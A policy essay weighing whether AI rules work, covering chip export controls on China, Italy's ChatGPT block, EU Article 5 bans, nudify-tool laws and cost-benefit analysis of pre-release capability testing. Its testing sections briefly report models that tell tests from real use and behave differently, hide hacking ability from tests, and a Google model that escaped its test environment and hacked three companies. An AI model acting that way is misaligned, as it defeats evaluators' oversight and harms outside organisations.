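China's compute has grown under the controls, but it might have grown far more without them. The damage smuggling did to the policy depends on how much more. Epoch's central figures imply that China held about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 0.7 million were smuggled. If China would have had 4 million without the controls, they reduced its compute by 2.1 million. Perfect enforcement would have reduced it by 2.8 million, so smuggling undid a quarter of the possible reduction. If China would have had 2.2 million, the controls reduced its compute by 0.3 million out of a possible 1 million, and smuggling undid 70 percent of the possible reduction.

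There is good evidence that China would have had much more compute without the limits. Chinese companies sought permission to buy 3.4 million H200s and similar chips in the six months to May 2026. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so these requests exceeded China's entire stock of compute, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. Companies that expect rationing may request more chips than they need, but even half of the requested chips would have increased the stock by about 60 percent.

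Prices also suggest that the controls have reduced access to chips. Epoch notes that smuggled chips could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would hardly pay that premium if they could get enough chips legally. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek delayed training a new model because it was using Huawei chips. The controls therefore almost certainly meet the any-reduction standard so far, although no one can say with confidence how large the reduction is.

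Chinese-made chips have replaced only part of what the controls cut off. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Nvidia's figures cover its sales to the whole world, however. Huawei matters more within China, since one year of its production exceeds Epoch's median estimate of everything smuggled into the country through 2025.

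Huawei's biggest problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies a chip with data fast enough to keep it working. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. American controls limit sales to China of both this memory and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Huawei's weakness is therefore better evidence for those controls than for the ban on selling finished chips, which gives Huawei customers it might otherwise lose to Nvidia.

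### Why is the gap between models smaller?

American AI companies have about sixteen times as much compute for training as Chinese ones, yet their best models are only about six and a half months ahead. Both figures come from the Institute for Progress, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the institute's calculation that such an advantage in compute would normally give a lead of about thirteen months, but that Chinese companies close roughly half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Export controls on chips can't prevent distillation, since a Chinese developer needs only access to an American model's answers.

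The size of the gap also depends on the test. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. On Arena's scale, that difference means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The gap was wider on cyber tasks, which are harder and more dangerous. The American and British governments found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July, was significantly worse at them than the latest American models.

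Many Chinese developers seem to have used rented or smuggled American chips to catch up, so the small gap doesn't show that chip controls matter little. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) expected China to remain at least a close second in AI, but also found that limited compute forced its companies to choose between improving their models quickly and preparing for further sanctions. Compute also determines how many people can use a model, so a country with an excellent model may still struggle to run it for all its potential customers.

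Compute is only weakly linked to model quality, so it is easy to exaggerate what a new restriction will achieve. ChinaTalk estimates that the November rule could give the United States six months of additional lead if the government enforces it, but it measures that lead in compute. The Institute for Progress's figures suggest a smaller effect on models. If a sixteenfold compute advantage (four doublings) gives a thirteen-month lead, each doubling adds about three months. Taking away a third of China's most useful compute would increase the American advantage by half, which by this rough calculation would add nearly two months to the lead, or about one month after accounting for distillation.

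### What have the controls cost?

Nobody has published a convincing total for the costs. Lost sales are the most obvious cost, but they are easy to overstate. Chinese companies wanted 3.4 million chips, and the government had not approved 2.5 million of them. At about $25,000 each, the value of H100s in Epoch's records of two smuggling cases, the unapproved chips would be worth more than $60 billion. But Nvidia could not have made most of those sales, because the full 3.4 million is more than half the number of chips Epoch expects it to produce in 2026, and it already has other customers for that output. Its loss would also be only the profit on the sales, which is less than the revenue.

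Official estimates leave out nearly all of these costs. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January 2026 rule to bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork. Investigations take far more work than that. The Justice Department has brought about six smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media, including one in which smugglers allegedly used dummy servers to fool American inspectors and a hairdryer to remove labels from the real servers. The smugglers' profits are also a harm created by the ban, as is any corruption, and prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

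SemiAnalysis reports that China has also retaliated by cutting off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, and that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Nvidia had to resume sales to China to restore those supplies. The threat of retaliation can also weaken enforcement. When officials accused Lutnick's department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, as Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports.

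Other countries bear some of the cost. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which affects lawful buyers as well as smugglers. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that the rule could end South-East Asia's data-centre boom. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for some chip designers in Israel, an American ally. How much these losses, and those of Chinese companies and their customers, count against the controls depends on how heavily an analyst weighs harm abroad.

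### Did the controls help China's chipmakers?

Critics and defenders of the limits often use different standards of success. Critics who point to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips usually count only an end to the activity as success, while defenders who point to China's shortage of compute count any reduction. Both are right about the facts. The same is true when one side cites the small gap between models and the other cites the large gap in compute.

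They do contradict each other about China's chip industry. Critics such as Castro and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. Nvidia also opposed the limits on renting, arguing that they would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). If Chinese developers cannot use American chips even abroad, they have more reason to write their software for Chinese ones, and Nvidia may then find it hard to win them back.

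Critics of the limits can point to Huawei's rapid growth. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose almost fourteenfold, from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. Futurum expects China to become self-sufficient in AI processors in 2027 or 2028.

Defenders reply that Beijing would have supported Huawei anyway. Their best evidence is that after Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another Nvidia chip, apparently to promote domestic alternatives, according to the Institute for Progress. If China's government is willing to turn Nvidia away, American sales can't do much to keep Huawei small. A critic could answer that Beijing had learned from three years of restrictions not to rely on American suppliers. China's purchase bans weaken the critics' case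 but don't disprove it.

McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should remain. Epoch supports the first claim, forecasting that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it got from all Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Rapid revenue growth wouldn't necessarily close this gap, because Huawei started from a very low level and Nvidia is growing too. Epoch's forecast is more persuasive than Futurum's because it identifies what limits production and estimates each supply of memory separately. But China could become self-sufficient while still well behind Nvidia, because it needs only enough chips for its own purposes.

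The two sides could test their claims by agreeing on what to measure. If the controls sped up China's chip industry, investment and output should have risen faster after October 2022 than earlier plans implied. Researchers could estimate the effect of selling more chips by checking whether Chinese companies that received H200s bought fewer chips from Huawei, but so few H200s have been delivered that there is little to study yet.

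### How soon might superintelligence arrive?

People who agree on all these effects may still reach opposite verdicts under the net-benefit standard, because the benefits of the controls come sooner than some of the harms. The controls reduce China's compute now, but if they also strengthen its chip industry, most of the resulting harm to the United States will come in the 2030s.

Suppose the controls benefit the United States by 10 units a year from 2027 to 2030, after which a stronger Chinese industry harms it by 5 units a year. Suppose also that superintelligence settles the competition when it arrives, so that later years don't count. If it arrives at the end of 2028, the controls have a net benefit of 20 units. If it arrives at the end of 2030, the net benefit is 40 units. If it arrives at the end of 2038, the later harm has cancelled the benefit, and if it arrives at the end of 2045,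 the controls have done 35 units of net harm.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues from short timelines that China cannot make its own compute quickly enough to matter by 2027, and forecasts a modest American lead even if the United States continues to enforce the controls badly. On that view, an eventual Chinese chip industry is a minor drawback, and smuggling is tolerable as long as it doesn't close the gap. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s, or never, should worry much more about Chinese self-reliance, and more about Nvidia's lost sales, which leave it less money for research.

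Each month of lead could also be more valuable if superintelligence arrives early, because the first country to build it might gain a lasting advantage. Being one month ahead at that moment could then matter more than being a year ahead today. But this supports the controls only if American companies would use the lead well. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be equally dangerous whoever built it would value the controls only if they slowed development everywhere.

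## Have bans on particular uses of AI succeeded?

Export controls limit who can buy AI hardware. Other rules allow the technology to be sold but ban particular uses of it. Most of these bans are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, and the one economists have studied most closely lasted only four weeks.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, then four months old. The Garante held that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data on a mass scale to train the system. Because the block was sudden and affected only one country, economists could compare Italy with its neighbours, as others had compared American states that banned alcohol with those that did not.

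Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, Italians became about 50 percent less likely to publish a release (a finished version of a program) in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, but the effect then disappeared. Only about 2.4 percent of these users published a release on a typical day, and broader measures of their output did not fall significantly.

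Italians also looked for ways round the block. On the first working day, searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user seem to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index. Over the week, about 9 percent more people used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost time finding a way back to ChatGPT.

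*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a later version of the study, replaced that result. It added Spain, expanded the sample to more than 36,000 users and found no overall fall in output. Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", such as a reported bug. But less experienced programmers became roughly 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their work. ChatGPT may have been distracting them. It may also have been misleading them, since in one test 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong.

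The 2024 study covered only four working days on either side of the block. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used four months of data on 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal, and found that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4 percent. Both findings could be right, because software projects take weeks and the effect of losing a helpful tool might not show up in four days. But unrelated events in Italy are also more likely to affect the result over a longer period.

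If the aim was to end Italians' use of ChatGPT, the block failed, because some seem to have got round it. It probably reduced use, since it could hardly have changed programmers' work unless some of them lost access, but none of these studies measured use directly. Whether the block had a net benefit depends on how the lost output compares with the privacy it protected. A 6.4 percent loss over 20 working days comes to about 1.3 days of output per programmer, but nobody has put a figure on the privacy.

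The Garante may have cared more about changing OpenAI's behaviour than about keeping Italians off ChatGPT. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. It later fined the company €15 million, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A Rome court annulled the order imposing the fine in March 2026 because the Garante lacked jurisdiction, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains.

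These figures are a poor guide to the harm a similar block would do today. Programmers in 2023 could still use GitHub Copilot, a specialised coding tool, and ChatGPT was much worse at programming than current models.

### The EU's list of forbidden practices

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act forbids practices that lawmakers considered unacceptable. The original list took effect on 2 February 2025.

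| Forbidden practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Only if it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Only if it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour | Only if it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality |
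| Collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexuality from biometric data | Some police uses allowed |
| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Allowed for some purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing terrorism |

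National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a firm with €1 million in turnover would risk at most €70,000.

The bans took effect eighteen months before the rules on enforcing them. The European Commission's own enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Governments were also slow to appoint authorities. As of March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In May, the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) described a "lack of practical experience with the prohibitions".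 No regulator seems to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December.

An absence of cases could mean that companies are obeying the law or that nobody is catching those that break it. Suppose 200 employers secretly use AI to read their workers' emotions, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of facing a case within a year. The chance of no cases is about 37 percent (0.995²⁰⁰), so a year without cases would be weak evidence of compliance. If each employer had a 10 percent chance, at least one case would be almost certain, and a year without any would be good evidence that few employers were breaking the law. With so few authorities in place, the real chance of detection was probably very low.

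The bans may also have worked without producing any cases if companies withdrew products before February 2025. Researchers could check by surveying workers or by looking for features that software companies sell elsewhere but switch off in Europe.

The Commission did look for evidence of harm, sorting 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, mostly taken from news reports. About a fifth fell under Article 5 or were similar enough to need a closer look, including cases of emotion recognition at work. But the incidents came from around the world, and most of the period was before the bans took effect, so they don't measure how often Europeans broke the law.

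### Laws against AI-made sexual images

The Commission's review also found that Article 5 did not cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. "Nudify" tools can turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude for as little as $1, and general chatbots can do it too. 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) reports a campaign group's estimate that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made about three million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026. X announced restrictions in January 2026.

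Governments have banned different activities. The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images but not to create them (National Law Review, *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026)). Since May 2026, platforms must also remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency (FTC (2026)). Britain bans both making and sharing the images, and its Crime and Policing Act 2026 also covers some of the tools for making them.

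The EU went further in restricting the tools. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned selling AI systems that are designed to make these images or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). It also bans using AI to make them. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. That description could lead people to apply the eradication standard to a rule that permits any image generator with reasonable safeguards.

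### Are fewer people using nudify tools?

Nine of the ten most visited nudify websites were still available in Germany and Italy on the morning the EU ban began. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that none of the ten rejected a realistic AI-generated picture of a person because of its content, and that six produced a nude for free. The sites mostly just asked users to tick a box confirming consent. This suggests their safeguards were poor, though the test can't prove it because it didn't use a real person's photograph. A test on the first day also can't show what enforcement will achieve.

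It does provide a baseline. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026, out of more than 38 million worldwide. Suppose EU visits fall to 4 million by October 2027 while visits from elsewhere rise by 10 percent. Without the ban, EU visits might also have risen by 10 percent, to 6.9 million, so the estimated reduction would be 2.9 million. If some Europeans used VPNs, their visits would seem to come from elsewhere, and the estimate would be too high.

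Earlier figures don't suggest that the American law reduced worldwide use. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. The total a year later was about four times as high. The two counts may cover different sites, and traffic might have grown faster without the law.

There is little public data on how many images platforms have removed under the Take It Down Act, and such data would be hard to interpret. Removals could rise because platforms were obeying the law or because people were posting more images. Reports from victims could rise because victims had somewhere to complain. Better measures would be the share of valid requests that platforms meet within 48 hours, how often removed images reappear, and anonymous surveys that ask the same questions each year. The FTC has sent warning letters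 to 12 nudify companies, which could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC).

#### App stores and copied models

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that nudify apps were easy to find in Apple's and Google's app stores in March 2026 but no longer appeared in the same searches by June. Yet in October the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) identified 135 apps, which it classed as nudify apps, that were available to test accounts for a 13-year-old. Its searches were for ordinary image and video editors, and its count included apps that could put someone in a bikini. The stores may therefore have hidden the most obvious apps while leaving similar functions available under other names. Removed apps also kept working on phones that already had them.

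Some developers have responded by disguising their products. IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as products such as pet-photo editors and language tutors. At one point its operators were registering about 30 new websites a week. This is displacement, but disguise also has a drawback for the seller. Installing an app through an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram seemed to be one way to unlock its hidden function, so the network depended partly on advertising that Meta, which owns both platforms, could remove.

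If success means ending the activity, these bans will almost certainly fail. Removing every app and website would not be enough. At least two of the ten leading sites appear to use Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. People who already have a copy can run it on their own computers, where app stores, web hosts and limits on new releases can't stop them.

They may still stop many casual users, who won't bother to set up a model themselves. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, about 31 percent of visits to the top ten sites come from search engines, social media and advertisements, and another 52 percent come from people who go directly to the site. If a search engine stopped listing the sites, those people could still reach them, but fewer new users would discover them.

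As with light drug users, stopping casual users would reduce the number of images by a smaller percentage than the number of users. But the number of victims might fall by a larger percentage than the number of images if casual users mostly target different people, such as their own classmates.

### When a ban costs little

A ban on nudify tools can pass the net-benefit standard even if it prevents only a small share of the abuse, because it takes away little of value. The EU ban still allows adults to make sexual images of themselves or of others who have given explicit consent. Some users enjoy making the forbidden images, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that many wanted to control or humiliate the women in them, and few people would give that enjoyment much weight against the victim's distress. Those who want the law to condemn the practice have a further reason to support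 a ban.

Suppose each harmful use of a tool does 50 units of harm and each legitimate use brings 1 unit of benefit. If 90 in 100 uses of a nudify app are harmful, preventing 100 uses avoids 4,500 units of harm and loses 10 units of benefit. If 1 in 100 uses of a general chatbot is harmful, preventing 100 uses avoids 50 units of harm and loses 99 units of benefit. Stricter enforcement of the chatbot ban would then increase the net loss, because it would prevent more legitimate uses along with the harmful ones.

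Even a nudify ban has some drawbacks. Apple told reporters that some apps on the Tech Transparency Project's list were ordinary editors that could not make nude images, according to IBTimes UK's *AI 'Nudify' Apps Downloaded by Accounts Posing as 13-Year-Olds Despite Safeguards* (2026). Safeguards in general image generators will also block some lawful requests. The EU reduced this problem by exempting edits that don't expose more of a person's body or change the nature of a sexual act. In the United States, a platform that has 48 hours to judge a difficult case may delete a lawful image to be safe. Prosecuting users could do even more harm, since some are schoolchildren and a criminal record could hurt them for years.

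The net benefit of some other bans in Article 5 is much harder to estimate. Live facial recognition might help police find a kidnapped child, but it subjects everyone who walks past the camera to a search. The law's exceptions preserve some of the most valuable uses but make violations harder to detect, because an outsider can't easily tell whether the police are looking for a terrorist or a protester.

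Emotion recognition also raises the question of whether a rule milder than a ban would be enough. Some groups asked the Commission to ban it in migration as well as in workplaces and schools. The Commission saw no immediate need, because it lacked evidence that the AI Act's existing rules for high-risk systems would fail to protect migrants. Those rules had not yet taken effect, so there was also no evidence that they would protect migrants.

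## What would success mean for testing AI models before release?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do serious harm or help someone else do it. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice network, or see how much it helps a novice plan work with a dangerous virus. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a frontier model the company introduced in September, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control.

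Testing an AI model before release prevents nothing unless somebody acts on the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that testers can overlook a capability or misjudge its importance, and that managers can override an accurate result because they have other priorities. A rule that requires testing but lets companies release a model regardless of the result is therefore not a ban, though the embarrassment of a bad result may make a company more cautious.

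Google did act on its test results for Argon. In a passage of its report quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, Google said it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the company's danger thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google added safeguards. It also gave the model first to trusted cybersecurity partners, according to *What is Gemini 4 Argon* in The Indian Express.

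### When is a test worth having?

Suppose a company must test every new model and may not release one that fails. Whether this requirement meets the net-benefit standard depends on six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Share of new models that are dangerous | 1% |
| s | Share of dangerous models that the gate stops | 60% |
| H | Harm that each dangerous model would do | $100 billion |
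| f | Share of safe models that the gate stops by mistake | 10% |
| D | Cost of stopping a safe model | $2 billion |
| C | Cost of testing one model | $0.05 billion |

The chance that a new model is dangerous and the gate stops it is b × s. Stopping it avoids H, so the expected gain per model is b × s × H. The chance that the model is safe and the gate stops it anyway is (1 − b) × f, and each such false alarm costs D. The company pays C whatever the result. The gate is therefore worth having if

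b × s × H > (1 − b) × f × D + C.

With the invented values, the gain is 0.01 × 0.6 × 100, or $0.60 billion per model. The cost is 0.99 × 0.1 × 2 + 0.05, or about $0.25 billion, so the gate passes. If the gate stopped only 20 percent of dangerous models, the gain would be $0.20 billion and the gate would fail. It would have to stop about 25 percent to break even.

Most of the models this gate stops are safe. Out of 1,000 new models, 10 are dangerous and the gate stops 6 of them, but it also stops 99 of the 990 safe ones. Developers would have good reason to complain that the gate is usually wrong when it stops a model. It would still be worth having, because releasing a dangerous model does fifty times as much damage as stopping a safe one.

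The condition compares the gate with releasing everything. If dangerous models are common enough, blocking every release may be better than testing. If 5 percent of models were dangerous, the gate would have a net benefit of $2.76 billion per model, compared with $3.10 billion for a ban on all releases, because the harm from dangerous models the gate missed would exceed the value of the products lost under the ban.

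Nobody knows most of these quantities. A company knows roughly what it spends on testing and can estimate the profit it loses through a delay, but not what its customers lose. H depends on disasters that have not happened. To measure s and f, testers would need models they already knew to be dangerous or safe. The mathematician Pollanen (2026) notes in *The Price of Correlated Tests* that public leaderboard scores cannot supply these error rates without further assumptions. Testing has also become less reliable, partly because some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently, according to research cited in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). C can also include harm to outsiders. In May 2026, a Google model escaped from a badly configured test and broke into three real companies' systems,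 according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

A weak test can still be useful if the company responds to a failed test with something cheaper than blocking the model. Suppose it releases the model with extra safeguards that prevent 80 percent of the harm and cost $0.2 billion. For the test that catches only 20 percent of dangerous models, the gain falls from $0.20 billion to $0.16 billion, but the cost falls from $0.25 billion to $0.07 billion, so the gain now exceeds the cost. Limiting early access to trusted partners, as Google did, is another such response.

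### Should a model have to pass more tests?

A company can stop more dangerous models by requiring each model to pass several tests, but every extra test gives a safe model another chance to fail. If the tests err independently, adding a second test with the same error rates raises the share of dangerous models stopped from 60 to 84 percent, because 40 percent pass the first test and 40 percent of those pass the second. It also raises the share of safe models stopped from 10 to 19 percent.

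| Tests a model must pass | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Gain ($ billion) | Cost ($ billion) | Net benefit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 84% | 19% | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 94% | 27% | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

The second test is barely worth adding. The third stops additional dangerous models but does more harm than good, so someone would add it to minimize dangerous releases but not to maximize net benefit.

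These figures are too optimistic if the tests make the same mistakes. A model that hides its hacking ability from one test will probably hide it from a similar one. If the second test errs on exactly the same models as the first, it adds $0.05 billion to the cost and stops nothing more.

Pollanen calculated how much difference shared mistakes can make. In his example, a company is choosing among 1,000 flawed versions of a model and 10 good ones. Each test passes 30 percent of the flawed versions and fails 5 percent of the good ones, and the company wants a version that passes every test to have a 99 percent chance of being good. If the tests err independently, 8 are enough. A flawed version passes all 8 about once in 15,000 times (0.3⁸), while a good one passes them all 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸).

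Pollanen then allowed the tests' errors to be correlated, on a scale from 0 for independent tests to 1 for tests that always agree about equally good or equally flawed versions. At a correlation of 0.3, the company needs 74 tests and keeps only 30 percent of the good versions. At 0.5, it needs 5,182 tests and keeps fewer than 10 percent. These results come from a mathematical model rather than from real tests, but they show that the number of tests is a poor measure of how safe a gate is. In another of his examples, a company with 500 versions and 12 tests assumes a correlation of 0.2 and expects to clear 0.4 flawed versions. If the correlation is actually 0.4, it should expect to clear 4.3.

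Allowing a few failures sometimes works better than requiring a model to pass every test. Pollanen found that, with 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes would meet the 99 percent target and keep almost every good version, whereas requiring all 20 would discard nearly two-thirds of the good versions. This applies only to tests that measure the same thing. For example, a model that helps people make biological weapons should not be approved because it did well on cybersecurity tests.

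### Three verdicts on one gate

Under the eradication standard, the gate succeeds only if no dangerous model is released. The original gate fails because 4 of the 10 dangerous models get through. Even a gate with a 99 percent chance of stopping each model would have only about a 90 percent chance of stopping all 10 (0.99^10). One miss matters less if the company runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it than if the model is open-weight.

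A gate that stops only 20 percent of dangerous models meets the any-reduction standard. So does a gate that blocks one model in ten at random, since it will occasionally block a dangerous one. Both gates fail the net-benefit standard on the invented figures.

A fair count also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Google tested Argon and restricted access to it under its own policy, so those steps would count as a success for a law requiring them only if Google would otherwise have stopped taking them. Testing that stops few models may still have worked, if companies made their models safer because they expected a test. This applies whether the company or a government can hold a model back.

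### What does one more model add?

H should include only the harm that stopping the model would prevent. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what people could already do with textbooks, search engines and other AI models. Suppose criminals could do $100 billion of damage with a new model and $70 billion without it. The marginal harm is $30 billion. The gate that stops 60 percent of dangerous models would then prevent an average of only $0.18 billion of harm per model, less than its cost of $0.25 billion.

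Google's thresholds use a version of this idea. They refer to "uplift", meaning the extra help that a model gives an attacker.

The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose a rule lets a company release any model that adds at most $5 billion of potential harm to what its rivals' models already make possible. If four companies release models in turn and each adds the full $5 billion, potential harm rises by $20 billion without anyone breaking the rule. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of the four releases, would reveal the increase.

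But a fixed baseline can exaggerate what one company achieves by withholding a model. If a rival already sells an equally capable model, criminals will use that one instead, which is a form of displacement. The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A company acting alone controls only its own releases, while an industry-wide rule can keep all four models off the market. So the same model can have a small marginal risk from the company's point of view and a large one from a regulator's. If someone has already released an equally capable open-weight model, even the regulator can't prevent much.

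This difference helps explain why promises to pause have weakened. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have diluted or dropped commitments to stop development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that some companies now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Each company can plausibly say that pausing alone would achieve little, but none will pause if they all wait for one another.

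### How much risk is acceptable?

A company that accepted no risk could release almost nothing, so companies have to decide how much risk to accept. Stelling and colleagues write that a company should first set a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It should then turn the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. For instance, if a model reaches a certain score on a hacking test, its safeguards must block a certain share of harmful requests. If the company can't make the safeguards work that well, it should pause development or release until it can.

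The net-benefit standard implies a threshold of its own. Let q be the probability that a particular model is dangerous, given its test result. Stopping the model avoids expected harm of q × H and loses (1 − q) × D, so the company should stop it if

q > D ÷ (H + D).

With D at $2 billion and H at $100 billion, the threshold is 2 ÷ 102, or about 2 percent. In the original example, 6 of the 105 models that fail the test are dangerous, so a model that fails has a 5.7 percent chance of being dangerous. A model that passes has about a 0.4 percent chance. The company should therefore stop models that fail and release those that pass. With the weaker test, which catches only 20 percent of dangerous models, a failure raises the chance to just under 2 percent, almost exactly the threshold. Following the result then makes hardly any difference, so the test is not worth $50 million.

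Someone might reasonably choose a stricter threshold. Under the formula, a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, but many people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. If the tolerance were a 0.1 percent chance of danger, the company would have to hold back even models that passed the test until it had a better test or better safeguards.

Companies have a financial reason to choose a looser threshold. Suppose a company would lose the whole $2 billion if it stopped a safe model but would pay for only a tenth of the harm if it released a dangerous one. Its threshold would be 2 ÷ 12, or about 17 percent, and it would release models that had failed the test. A company may have better motives than profit, but this gap is a good reason to let outsiders see and challenge the threshold.

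At present, outsiders often have little to challenge. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure.

### What do the grades measure?

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, which describe how the companies will identify and control catastrophic risks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Low scores are unsurprising in a young industry, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent. Some gaps have little to do with the difficulty of the science. For example, seven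 of the companies scored zero on internal audits, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, published grades that seven outside experts gave nine companies. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C+ for risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities.

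Both assessments ranked Anthropic's framework first, but one scored it 34 percent and the other graded it B−, which give very different impressions of it. The documents varied in age, and each set of graders chose its own criteria and weights. The results are more useful for comparing companies and finding gaps than for judging how safe any company is.

A company can also have a procedure without reducing harm. Stelling and colleagues scored whether companies' documents contained a commitment, not how good it was, and they warned that actual practice might differ. A company could improve its score by appointing a risk officer whom everyone ignored, and one with careful engineers could score low because it had written little down.

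The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had set thresholds but had no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about release. A company that never acts on its test results stops no dangerous models, however accurate the tests are, so s is zero and its spending on testing is wasted. If the company in the worked example ignored half of its failed tests at random, the gate's net benefit would fall from $0.35 billion to $0.15 billion per model.

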